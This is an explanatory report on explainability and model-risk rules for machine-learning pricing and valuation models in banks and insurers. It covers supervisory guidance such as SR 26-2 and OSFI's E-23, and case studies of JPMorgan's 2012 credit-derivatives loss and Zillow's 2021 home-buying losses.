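# Explainability and model-risk rules for machine-learning pricing and valuation in banks and insurers

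## How banks and insurers use machine learning to set prices and values

A pricing model is a quantitative method for calculating the value of an asset or contract, or the price a firm offers a customer. Banks have to value every derivative they hold (a contract whose payoff depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate) and the house behind each mortgage. They also have to set a rate for each borrower. Insurers have to quote a premium before they know what the policy will cost them. For decades, most of these models were formulas or tables that a trained person could follow from start to finish. With machine learning, developers choose a flexible type of model instead of writing out the whole formula, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples.

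The result can be a black-box model, meaning one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal calculation nobody can usefully follow. How much this matters depends partly on whether anyone can later find out that a price was wrong, which varies considerably between derivatives, houses and insurance policies.

### What "correct" means for a derivative, a house and a premium

Some derivatives have no quick pricing formula, so banks value them by simulating thousands of possible paths for the share price or by solving an equation numerically. This is slow when a trading desk wants values for a whole book under many scenarios. The desk can instead use a pricing surrogate, a neural network trained to reproduce the slower method's output. For example, a surrogate might value an option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a later date, under a model in which the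 share's volatility also moves at random. Its inputs are the share price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and a few numbers that describe how volatility behaves. Its output is the option's value.

A surrogate counts as correct if it gives the same results as the slow method. This makes it unusually easy to check, because the bank can run the slow method on as many fresh cases as its computing budget allows and measure the difference. But if the slow method rests on bad assumptions, a surrogate can pass every such check and still be wrong about the market.

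A trading desk rarely needs the price alone, as Noguer i Alonso (2026) points out in *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance*. Traders hedge with sensitivities (the "Greeks"), the rates at which a value changes with inputs such as the share price or volatility, and a neural network can get the values nearly right but the sensitivities wrong. Noguer i Alonso tested this on the Black–Scholes formula, the textbook formula for a simple option, which gives an exact answer for comparison. Training the network on sensitivities as well as values cut the error in vega, the sensitivity to volatility, by roughly 40%, but improved the accuracy of the prices only modestly.

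A mortgage lender's valuation model has to learn from past sales, because there is no slow but trusted method of valuing a house for it to copy. It estimates the market price from inputs that might include floor area, location, age, type of building and the prices of recent sales nearby. The lender uses the estimate to decide how much to lend against the property. The test is to compare the estimate with the price at which the house later sells, but most houses don't sell in a given year, so most estimates have no sale price to compare with. When a house does sell, the price reflects one buyer and one seller on one day, and the market may have moved since the valuation, so the tester has to separate the model's error from the market's movement.

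Trading desks also have to value options that nobody has quoted that day. Noguer i Alonso describes early work on neural networks that turn scattered option quotes into a smooth volatility surface, which a desk can use to value the unquoted options. The desk can check those values against later trades.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a motor premium that depends mainly on driving history, vehicle type and location, an example borrowed from the international body of insurance supervisors. Those three factors are the model's inputs, and its output is the expected cost of claims over the policy year. The insurer's pricing team uses that output, adding expenses and profit to reach the premium. A loan-rate model works the same way but predicts defaults instead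 of claims.

An insurer cannot judge a premium from one driver's claims. A driver with a 5% chance of a claim will most likely have none, so a year without a claim doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The insurer has to compare expected and actual claims across a group, and chance affects those totals too. Among 1,000 such drivers it should expect about 50 claims in a year, but the count could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64 by chance. Injury claims can also take years to settle, which delays the comparison.

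A firm's pricing also affects the data it collects. Customers who get a quote that is too high go elsewhere, so the insurer never learns what their claims would have cost, and a bank observes defaults only among the people it lent to. Insurers also often have little data to start with. According to a Bank of England summary of roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025, some insurers hear from a customer only at the annual renewal or when there is a claim, whereas a bank can see its customers' transactions.

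### GLMs, boosted trees and neural networks

The standard insurance pricing model is the generalised linear model (GLM). It gives each rating factor a visible coefficient, and in motor insurance these coefficients usually multiply a base price. With invented numbers, a driver under 25, in a city, with a small car might be charged £400 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = £648. Anyone can see that being under 25 adds 50% to the price and can challenge that figure. However, a GLM contains only the effects its builders include. If young drivers in powerful cars cost far more to insure than the two multipliers together imply, someone has to notice and add a term for the combination.

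Gradient-boosted trees find such combinations without anyone specifying them. A decision tree is a set of if-then questions, such as whether the driver is under 25 and, if so, whether the car is powerful. Boosting starts with one small tree, measures its errors, builds another small tree to correct part of them, and repeats this hundreds of times. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues class a single decision tree as inherently interpretable because a person can read it, but they cite research suggesting that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes. A model with 500 trees of eight end points each has 4,000 end points, and it adds up 500 numbers to price one driver. Age may appear in many of the trees, each time next to some other factor, so a reader can't isolate a single "effect of age".

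A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. Even a small network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,929 adjustable numbers. The bank can inspect all of them, but this does not help explain the output, because no weight stands for anything like "city" or "time to expiry" and the effect of each depends on all the others. Large networks can have more parameters than there are data points to train them on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues judge that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs.

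Boosted trees and neural networks are difficult to explain because the full calculation is too long for a person to hold in mind, and the firm has no shorter version. This is true even when the firm built the model itself and has the complete calculation on file. A firm that bought its model from a vendor may not have the complete calculation, which is a separate problem.

### Interpretability and explainability

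The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" appear throughout the rules and the technical literature, and people use them loosely. The FSI paper distinguishes them. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. Explainability is how far someone can explain to a person why the model produced that output. On these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but not every explainable model is interpretable. The GLM above is both. A boosted-tree model is barely interpretable, but a firm may still be able to explain its prices by applying a separate method afterwards, such as Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs.

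The definitions here are the FSI paper's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, in NIST's 2023 usage explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, and what the decision means to the user. A vendor that follows NIST could therefore call a product "interpretable" when it supplies reasons with each output, while a validator who follows the FSI paper would take the word to mean that the product's inner workings are readable. It helps to look for the definition first when checking a product description.

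Both properties are matters of degree. An assessor may only be able to answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the use and on who is asking. Most people would hesitate to call a GLM with a few hundred interaction terms readable.

Firms have begun to argue that interpretability is the wrong goal for the most complex systems. At the Bank of England roundtables, several participants said the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was untenable, or at least not fully effective, as AI models grow more complex. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes. They were talking largely about generative AI and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and they have an obvious interest in lighter requirements. Their argument still has some force for a surrogate model, whose outputs a bank can test almost without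 limit, but less for a premium model, whose test results take years to arrive.

### Model risk and the life of a model

Model risk is the possibility of loss or other harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse deserves as much attention as error, because a model can work as its builders intended and still give bad results when someone applies it in the wrong setting. A house-price model that works well on suburban semi-detached houses can be badly off on farms, and a surrogate model trained on calm markets may produce nonsense when volatility doubles. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) uses a similarly wide definition. The *Backgrounder* to its new guideline defines model risk to include adverse outcomes from the design, development, implementation or use of models, and the guideline applies to traditional actuarial models as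 well as machine learning.

Firms manage this risk by controlling a model throughout its life. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* divides that life into design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. This report treats approval as a separate stage and uses plainer names: design, validation, approval, use, monitoring and retirement. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy, model risk management*, will then cover insurers as well as deposit-takers, while the current version covers only deposit-takers. US agencies have also revised their guidance, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replacing a 2011 letter.

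To design a motor premium model, the pricing team might write down what the model is for, pick the claims data and build it. People able to challenge the developers then validate the model by assessing whether it works as intended and where its limits lie. A named manager or committee approves it, perhaps for private cars only and with a cap on how far any premium may move at renewal. Once the model feeds live quotes, new mistakes become possible, such as the quotation system sending it the driver's age in the wrong field.

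Monitoring compares the model's outputs with actual claims and checks whether new customers still resemble those in the original data. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), a law firm's account, lists what the monitoring standards should contain, including thresholds for a breach, contingency plans and a route for escalating problems. Torys also describes a duty, when a model is retired, to alert the model's stakeholders and watch for downstream effects, since a sales forecast or reserving calculation may still depend on the old model's output.

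OSFI notes that the stages need not come in sequence. A model can return to design after a breach in monitoring, and certainly should if it fails validation. The model's use also affects which stages need the most effort. A bank can settle most questions about a surrogate in validation, before any trader relies on it. An insurer has to approve a premium model on past claims and then wait for new ones, so it has to rely much more on monitoring.

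### How widely firms use machine learning for pricing

The insurance broker WTW polled 59 insurers in Canada and the United States for its 2026 survey. Close to 80% use advanced rating and pricing models, and another 11% plan to introduce them soon, according to the Insurance Institute's *How AI investment affects profitability and premium growth* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that all of the insurers selling personal motor cover use these models, as do nearly all of those selling home insurance.

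The label "advanced rating and pricing models" doesn't specify a technique and could cover a GLM as easily as a neural network. The share of insurers that set premiums with boosted trees or neural networks could therefore be well below 80%. The survey doesn't cover banks.

WTW also found that, between 2022 and 2024, insurers with more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios (claims and expenses as a share of premiums) six percentage points lower than those of slower adopters. Larger insurers use more analytics and differ from small ones in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the models lowered the ratios.

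Figures for AI use in general are higher but are weak evidence about pricing. The latest for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024. The regulators warned against comparing the two years directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported, and the largest area of use was operations and IT.

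Surveys of insurers alone also show that AI tools are spreading but still at an early stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of 347 insurers polled by the EU's insurance supervisor had implemented generative AI, though most applications were still proofs of concept. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reports that only about 20% of the 152 insurers and managing agents surveyed by the rating agency AM Best considered themselves at an advanced stage with AI of any kind.

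In the UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, which makes the vendor problem more pressing. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

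## Why supervisors want prices to be explainable

### The Basel Committee's "black box" remark

Supervisors wanted banks to understand their models long before machine learning was common. In January 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, consulted on letting banks use their own borrower ratings to work out how much capital to hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Some banks would take their ratings from statistical models of default. In *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), the Committee wrote that a "'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in the ratings or the default estimates. It wanted staff to clearly understand the main inputs and the method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still quote the remark in their 2025 paper on AI.

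A formula in the 2001 document shows how much depends on those estimates. Suppose a bank has £100 million of three-year loans and would lose half of whatever defaults. If its model puts the yearly chance of default at 1%, the formula gives a risk weight of 125%, and at the usual 8% minimum the bank needs £10 million of capital. If the true chance is 2%, the weight should be 192% and the capital £15.4 million, so the bank is £5.4 million short. It should also expect to lose £1 million a year rather than the £500,000 it has allowed for. It is probably charging too little for the loans, because the Committee expected banks to use the same ratings when they evaluated loan prices.

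A low estimate of risk benefits a bank by reducing its capital requirements, at least until losses occur. The Committee therefore asked for plausible and intuitive rating factors, so that banks would build ratings to distinguish risk rather than to minimise those requirements.

### What supervisors fear, and who would be hurt

Insurance supervisors are concerned about underpricing that nobody notices. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* in July 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the IAIS warns that underpriced risks can go undetected when a model is hard to explain, and can eventually damage the insurer's profits and balance sheet. Suppose a boosted-tree model puts expected claims at £425 a year for each of 10,000 drivers of a new electric car, and the true figure is £500. The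 insurer loses £750,000 a year, and probably more as the low quotes attract more of these drivers. Shareholders bear the loss first, but policyholders suffer too if the insurer can no longer pay claims. The claims will eventually reveal the mistake, but an explanation could reveal it before the first policy is sold. It would show that the model takes £75 off for this car, and an actuary who knows that the data contain only 200 such cars would question the reduction.

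Wrong values in a bank's accounts are harder to spot, because no customer pays them. If a model overvalues a derivative, the bank reports a profit it has not made, may pay dividends and bonuses out of it, and holds too little capital against the position. The bank's shareholders and lenders bear the loss, and depositors may too if the bank fails. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which has warned that people cannot understand, explain or reproduce some AI results and so cannot assess them critically. A bank can make results reproducible without explaining them, by keeping a fixed copy of the model and its inputs, but an explanation also helps it check a value without a trade to compare it with. For example, the holder of a simple option should gain when volatility rises, so if the explanation shows a loss, something is wrong with the model.

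Supervisors also want to hold people responsible for a firm's numbers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made senior management and the board ultimately responsible for the integrity of a bank's ratings, and many current guidelines call for them to understand models well enough to challenge them. A manager who does not know what drives a price can only accept or reject it. If the price is wrong, the manager can blame the model or the vendor while shareholders or customers bear the loss. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. An explanation would give managers something specific to question and would take away that excuse. They need much less detail than a validator does, perhaps only the main drivers of the price and the conditions in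 which the model becomes unreliable.

Unlawful discrimination hurts customers directly, and a model can produce it without using ethnicity or sex as an input. What counts as unlawful depends on the product and the country (see the section on customer prices). An explanation might show that a postcode adds £90 to a premium, but not that the postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. To find that out, the insurer has to test outcomes by comparing prices across groups. Explanations are more useful to individual customers, who can get a record corrected if they learn that their premium rose because of an accident that never happened.

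Finally, many firms could make the same error at once. If ten lenders value homes with the same vendor's model, and the model overvalues new flats by 10%, all ten lend too much against them. They may then have to sell repossessed flats at the same time, which pushes prices down further and hurts other owners as well as the lenders. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say only that poor explainability "could potentially contribute" to such system-wide risk, and their caution seems right. This is the weakest reason for demanding explanations, because a supervisor learns nothing about the other nine lenders from one lender's explanation. A list of which firms use which vendors and data would be more informative.

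### The case for testing instead of understanding

One argument against requiring explainable prices is that a price is useful if it is accurate, and a firm can measure accuracy directly by comparing prices with outcomes. An explanation only lets a person judge whether the price seems reasonable, and people often find wrong answers reasonable. On this view, a bank that has tested a model thoroughly does not need to understand it, and a supervisor who insists on understanding may force the bank to use a worse model.

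Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the Dutch central bank and markets authority of how a reviewer who relied on intuition could reject a better estimate. The capital rules still ask for results that are "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model can produce a counterintuitive estimate of credit exposure that turns out to be better than the traditional one.

Supervisors already rely on outcome tests in one part of banking. Banks calculate a value at risk (VaR) for their trading positions, which for regulatory purposes is a loss they should exceed on only about one day in a hundred, and then count the days on which they lost more. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* reports that JPMorgan had two such days in one quarter, making six in nine months, when about two would be normal. The count automatically raised the bank's risk-weighted assets by $4.1 billion,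 without anyone having to explain the VaR model. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, that means roughly $330 million more capital.

Lawyers and insurers have made related objections. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, concludes that current model-risk rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models, and could deprive banks of better risk management, if supervisors applied them strictly. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA), in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be 'balanced and proportionate'* (2025), told the IAIS that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete and hold the industry back. GFIA's view is unsurprising, since it represents the firms that would have to comply. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write from the supervisors' side, also accept that some hard-to-explain models should be allowed, under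 conditions a later section covers.

Canada's OSFI and the Global Risk Institute have pointed out that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Where the two perform equally well, there is little reason to accept the one that is harder to explain.

### Where there is too little to test

JPMorgan gets a new VaR result every trading day, but many of the things banks value rarely trade. Suppose a bank holds £500 million of an illiquid derivative, and its model overvalues the position by 3%, or £15 million. Twelve comparable trades take place in a year, at prices that scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10% because buyers and sellers have their own reasons for trading. The average of those twelve prices has a standard error of about 2.9% (10% divided by the square root of 12). Chance alone would produce a gap of about 3%, so the bank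 can't tell from these trades that its model is wrong. It would need around 44 trades, which would take more than three and a half years, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

In 2001 the Basel Committee judged that tests of default estimates have less statistical power than tests of market-risk models, mainly because banks have fewer past observations. For that reason it declined to set a numerical pass mark. A model may pass such tests only because they are too weak to detect its faults.

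Tests also reveal little about how a model will perform in conditions that are absent from the data. The Committee asked for at least five years of history, drawn from conditions relevant to the present and the foreseeable future, but five years of data can easily include no recession. A default model can predict well on thousands of loans it has never seen, but if all of them were made in good times, the results don't show how it would perform in a year when unemployment doubles. Even daily tests have this weakness, because they detect the problem only after the market has changed and the bank has lost money. JPMorgan's extra capital charge followed the quarter in which the US announced large tariffs, and Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that breaches across US banks reached their highest level since 2021. Goldman Sachs lost $153 million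 and $142 million on its two breach days.

Someone who understands a model can at least ask how it would behave in conditions nobody has observed. If a house-price model extends recent price growth into the future, its values will be too high when growth stops, and a reviewer can work this out before that happens. To do so, the reviewer has to know how the model uses recent prices, which a list of the inputs that mattered most for one house would not show. The reviewer's judgement about a future recession is also untested.

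This reply is much weaker for a pricing surrogate, because the bank can check the surrogate against the slow method at any time, even in conditions that have never occurred, such as a volatility of 80%. If the bank draws 10,000 cases at random and every error is within tolerance, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 cases drawn the same way would fail. At one second per slow valuation, the test takes under three hours. The bank must also test the sensitivities and search the extremes separately, since random draws may miss them. People still need to understand the slow method, but its developers have normally written out its assumptions in full.

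### JPMorgan's credit-derivatives loss, 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost about $6 billion on a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Both its risk figure and its valuations of the positions were misleading.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new value-at-risk (VaR) model in January 2012. The change cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million while traders were still adding to their position, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The model ran on spreadsheets, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that JPMorgan's own review of its trading loss partly blamed a formula error in one of them, which lowered the VaR.

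According to that report, which the bank published in January 2013, the modeller meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every measured move. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the spreadsheet gave a move of 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2) instead of 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1). This made the positions look much less volatile than they were.

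Dealers quote a lower price to buy a derivative and a higher price to sell it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had usually valued its positions near the midpoint. The Senate subcommittee found that, as losses grew in early 2012, the office's traders moved their values towards whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

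Explanation methods for black-box models would have helped very little here. The spreadsheet was readable, and a validator who recalculated one row by hand could have found the mistake. According to JPMorgan's report, the bank's reviewers required only limited back-testing before they approved the model. An explanation in the ordinary sense would have helped. Someone should have asked why the estimated risk of a growing position had halved overnight, and refused to approve the model until the developers could account for the difference. Comparing a new model's results with those of the old one is a routine check. The traders chose the position values themselves, so there was no model to explain. For those values, the bank needed independent staff with the authority to replace them with market values.

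### Zillow's home-buying losses, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, used algorithms to value homes, which it bought, renovated and tried to resell. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. It wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

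Press reports give different third-quarter losses because they use different lines of Zillow's accounts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a loss of more than $380 million for the operation, which matches Zillow's adjusted figure before interest, tax and some other costs. The segment's full loss before tax was $422 million. Both figures already include the write-down.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 for each home it bought. The Inquirer also cited a Bloomberg report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, which makes the error around 8% of a typical price. An error of that size would be tolerable in a website's estimate of a house's value, but Zillow was buying homes at the prices it estimated.

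Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. The company also said that its home-buying business would need too much equity capital to become consistently profitable, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Blaming the market is convenient for a company whose model has failed, although the pandemic housing market was certainly unusual.

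A breakdown of each Zillow valuation by floor area, location and recent nearby sales would probably have looked sensible, but it would not have made future prices easier to predict. An explanation of the whole model might have helped more, if it had shown how heavily the offers relied on recent price growth. Zillow could have learned the same thing without examining how the model worked, by running a stress test that lowered the rate of price growth and recalculated the offers.

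Zillow also had to test its model on the homes it bought. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The errors cancel out on average, but the owner with the higher offer is more likely to sell, so the company is more likely to buy the house it overvalued. This bias would show up in a test on the company's purchases but not in a test on all houses. Zillow's announcement did not separate this effect from the change in the market.

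Such a test depends on resales, which lagged well behind purchases. At least 6,648 of the homes Zillow bought in the third quarter had no resale price to check against, even if every home it sold that quarter had also been bought that quarter. Limiting new purchases until enough earlier ones had sold would have reduced the loss, whether the model or the market was at fault.

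## Which model-risk rules apply to a bank's pricing model

A bank that builds an algorithm to value houses, derivatives or loans has to decide whether it counts as a model, whose guidance covers it and which risk tier it belongs in. The tier determines how much validation, documentation and monitoring the model gets. Banking supervisors' guidance on models did not apply to Zillow's home-buying algorithm because Zillow was not a bank.

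On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new joint model-risk guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Bank policies and vendor brochures from before that date probably cite documents that the agencies have since withdrawn.

### What counts as a model

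The interagency *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve attached to SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules or software not based on such theory.

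A neural network that values options and a boosted-tree model of house prices are both models under this definition. A rate sheet that adds half a percentage point to the rate on any loan above 80% of the property's value is not a model, because using it takes only one comparison and one addition. But if a default model produced the half point, that default model is in scope, and the bank should list it even if no loan officer sees it.

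Despite the exclusion for spreadsheets, a calculation can count as a model whatever software it runs on. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model ran on spreadsheets, but it would count as a model today because it applied statistical theory to estimate a loss.

The word "complex" was not in the 2011 definition, and the agencies have not explained how complex a method now has to be. A bank could argue that a two-factor regression for pricing car loans is too simple to qualify, and the wording might support that, although the regression could misprice thousands of loans. It seems safer to list such a tool and rate it low, which takes very little work.

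Other supervisors use wider definitions. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also treats methods that output a category or a recommendation as models. The PRA explained in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include machine-learning systems that recommend products to customers. It also asks banks to consider model controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. A large rules engine that sets loan rates could therefore fall outside the US definition but still need controls in the UK.

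Canada's OSFI uses a broader definition, which covers anything that applies assumptions or statistical techniques to input data to produce results. Firms complained during the consultation that this was too broad, and OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". It limits the work by requiring an inventory listing and the full set of controls only for models with more than negligible risk.

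The new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, apply to AI rather than to models in general. A pricing surrogate is AI and falls within the guidelines, but the slow simulation it copies may follow a written formula and fall outside them. Because the assumptions most likely to be wrong about the market are in the simulation, a bank in Singapore should validate the two together, even if the guidelines cover only the surrogate.

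### What the US agencies withdrew

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017, but it kept the main ideas. Validators still assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with outcomes and check how the bank monitors it. Banks still need "effective challenge", the agencies' term for criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed.

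The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, lists the documents the OCC rescinded. They include the OCC's own copy of the 2011 guidance, a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, the manual its examiners use.

The loss of the booklet matters most for black-box pricing models, because the booklet addressed the explainability of AI and SR 26-2 has no comparable discussion. The word "explainability" does not appear in SR 26-2, and "interpretability" appears once.

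The OCC says the agencies plan to ask banks for information about model risk management and their use of AI, so more detailed guidance may follow. For now, a US bank that wants a detailed standard for explaining a model has to write its own or use one from abroad.

### Which US banks the guidance covers, and with what force

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They say it may also matter to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its activities go beyond ordinary community banking. A $12 billion bank that makes local mortgages can probably rely on its usual risk controls. If the same bank starts selling structured notes and values them with a neural network, it should treat the guidance as relevant to that network. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual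 model validation.

The guidance is not binding on any bank, regardless of size. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Such a practice is, roughly, imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss.

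An examiner cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, even if the bank has never validated the network that values its largest derivatives book. But if nobody at the bank can show that the values are reliable, and its reported capital depends on them, the examiner could call that an unsafe practice. If the values are wrong, the bank's regulatory reports may also be wrong, which can break the law. Values used in accounts and capital calculations have their own binding rules, which the next section covers.

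The softer approach lets banks stop writing long validation reports on models that hardly matter and spend the time on those that do. It probably works least well for models of moderate importance. A loan-rate model that loses a large bank $5 million a year is unlikely to make the bank unsafe, so an examiner who finds that nobody has tested it has few grounds to cite the bank. Shareholders must then rely on the bank's managers to have such models tested.

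SR 26-2 also defines model risk narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so it might not cover a model that overcharges one group of borrowers without costing the bank anything. Lending and consumer law deals with that harm, and a bank needs to test for it separately.

### How materiality sets the amount of work

Under SR 26-2, a bank rates a model by its materiality and inherent risk together. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, and the bank can measure it in money, for example by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk.

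Inherent risk depends on the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. A deep neural network has more inherent risk than a formula with four inputs, even if both value the same contracts.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept very light oversight of models that a bank judges immaterial. The bank may only need to identify such a model and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material later. Either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to justify closer oversight, so even a small model warrants it if it calculates regulatory capital.

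### The single mention of interpretability

The most useful passage in SR 26-2 for a black-box model concerns conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A validator can usually assess this for a traditional pricing formula by working through the theory, but a neural network has little theory to examine. Where a review of the theory is less practical, the agencies let validators turn to alternatives, and they name "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as examples.

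The "or" in that phrase means a validator can benchmark a pricing surrogate against the slow method without also having to show which inputs drove each value. That seems appropriate for a surrogate.

It works less well for a loan-rate model, because there is no slow but trusted method to check the model against. The validator can compare the model with a challenger, such as a simple regression on the same loans, but a difference between the two doesn't show which is wrong. If the black box estimates one borrower's chance of default at 2% and the regression estimates 4%, the validator needs to know what the black box picked up that the regression missed. That is hard to find out without some kind of explanation.

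The agencies do not define "interpretability measures". Most of the tools a bank would use here, such as Shapley values, provide what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call explainability rather than interpretability. A bank should write down which tools it means by the term and why it trusts them for the model in question.

The agencies are also flexible about who validates a model and when. They say the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank considers the model's limitations, tells those affected and adds controls such as a cap on use. For example, a trading desk might use an unvalidated surrogate for indicative quotes while the slow method still produces the official values.

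### Generative AI, agents and "super intelligence"

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Its principles apply to other AI models, so boosted trees and the neural networks usually used for pricing are in scope. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance excludes, including generative AI.

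Many systems will combine models that SR 26-2 covers with models it doesn't. A lender might use a language model to turn phrases in surveyors' reports, such as "signs of damp", into a condition score, which a boosted-tree model then uses to value the house. SR 26-2 covers the tree model but not the language model. The validator still has to test the scores, perhaps by having surveyors score a sample of the same reports, because input quality is part of the valuation model's inherent risk.

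On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC uses the new term for the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework therefore covers more than what AI researchers usually call "superintelligence", which is a system far more capable than people, and the new name is confusing for that reason.

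The definition covers all AI, but the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and points to its April guidance for other AI. An examiner reviewing an ordinary pricing network should therefore start with SR 26-2. If an AI agent uses that network to make binding offers to borrowers, both the framework and SR 26-2 are relevant.

Complexity raises a model's inherent risk under SR 26-2, but the framework allows a bank to base its rating on the consequences of a failure, how much agency it delegates and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, an agent that can reprice a whole loan book overnight would need more control than a more sophisticated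 network whose suggestions a person approves.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating a use of AI. The firm notes that the OCC framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new regulatory expectations. The framework is still worth reading before an examination because it shows what examiners may ask about.

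### The UK's SS1/23

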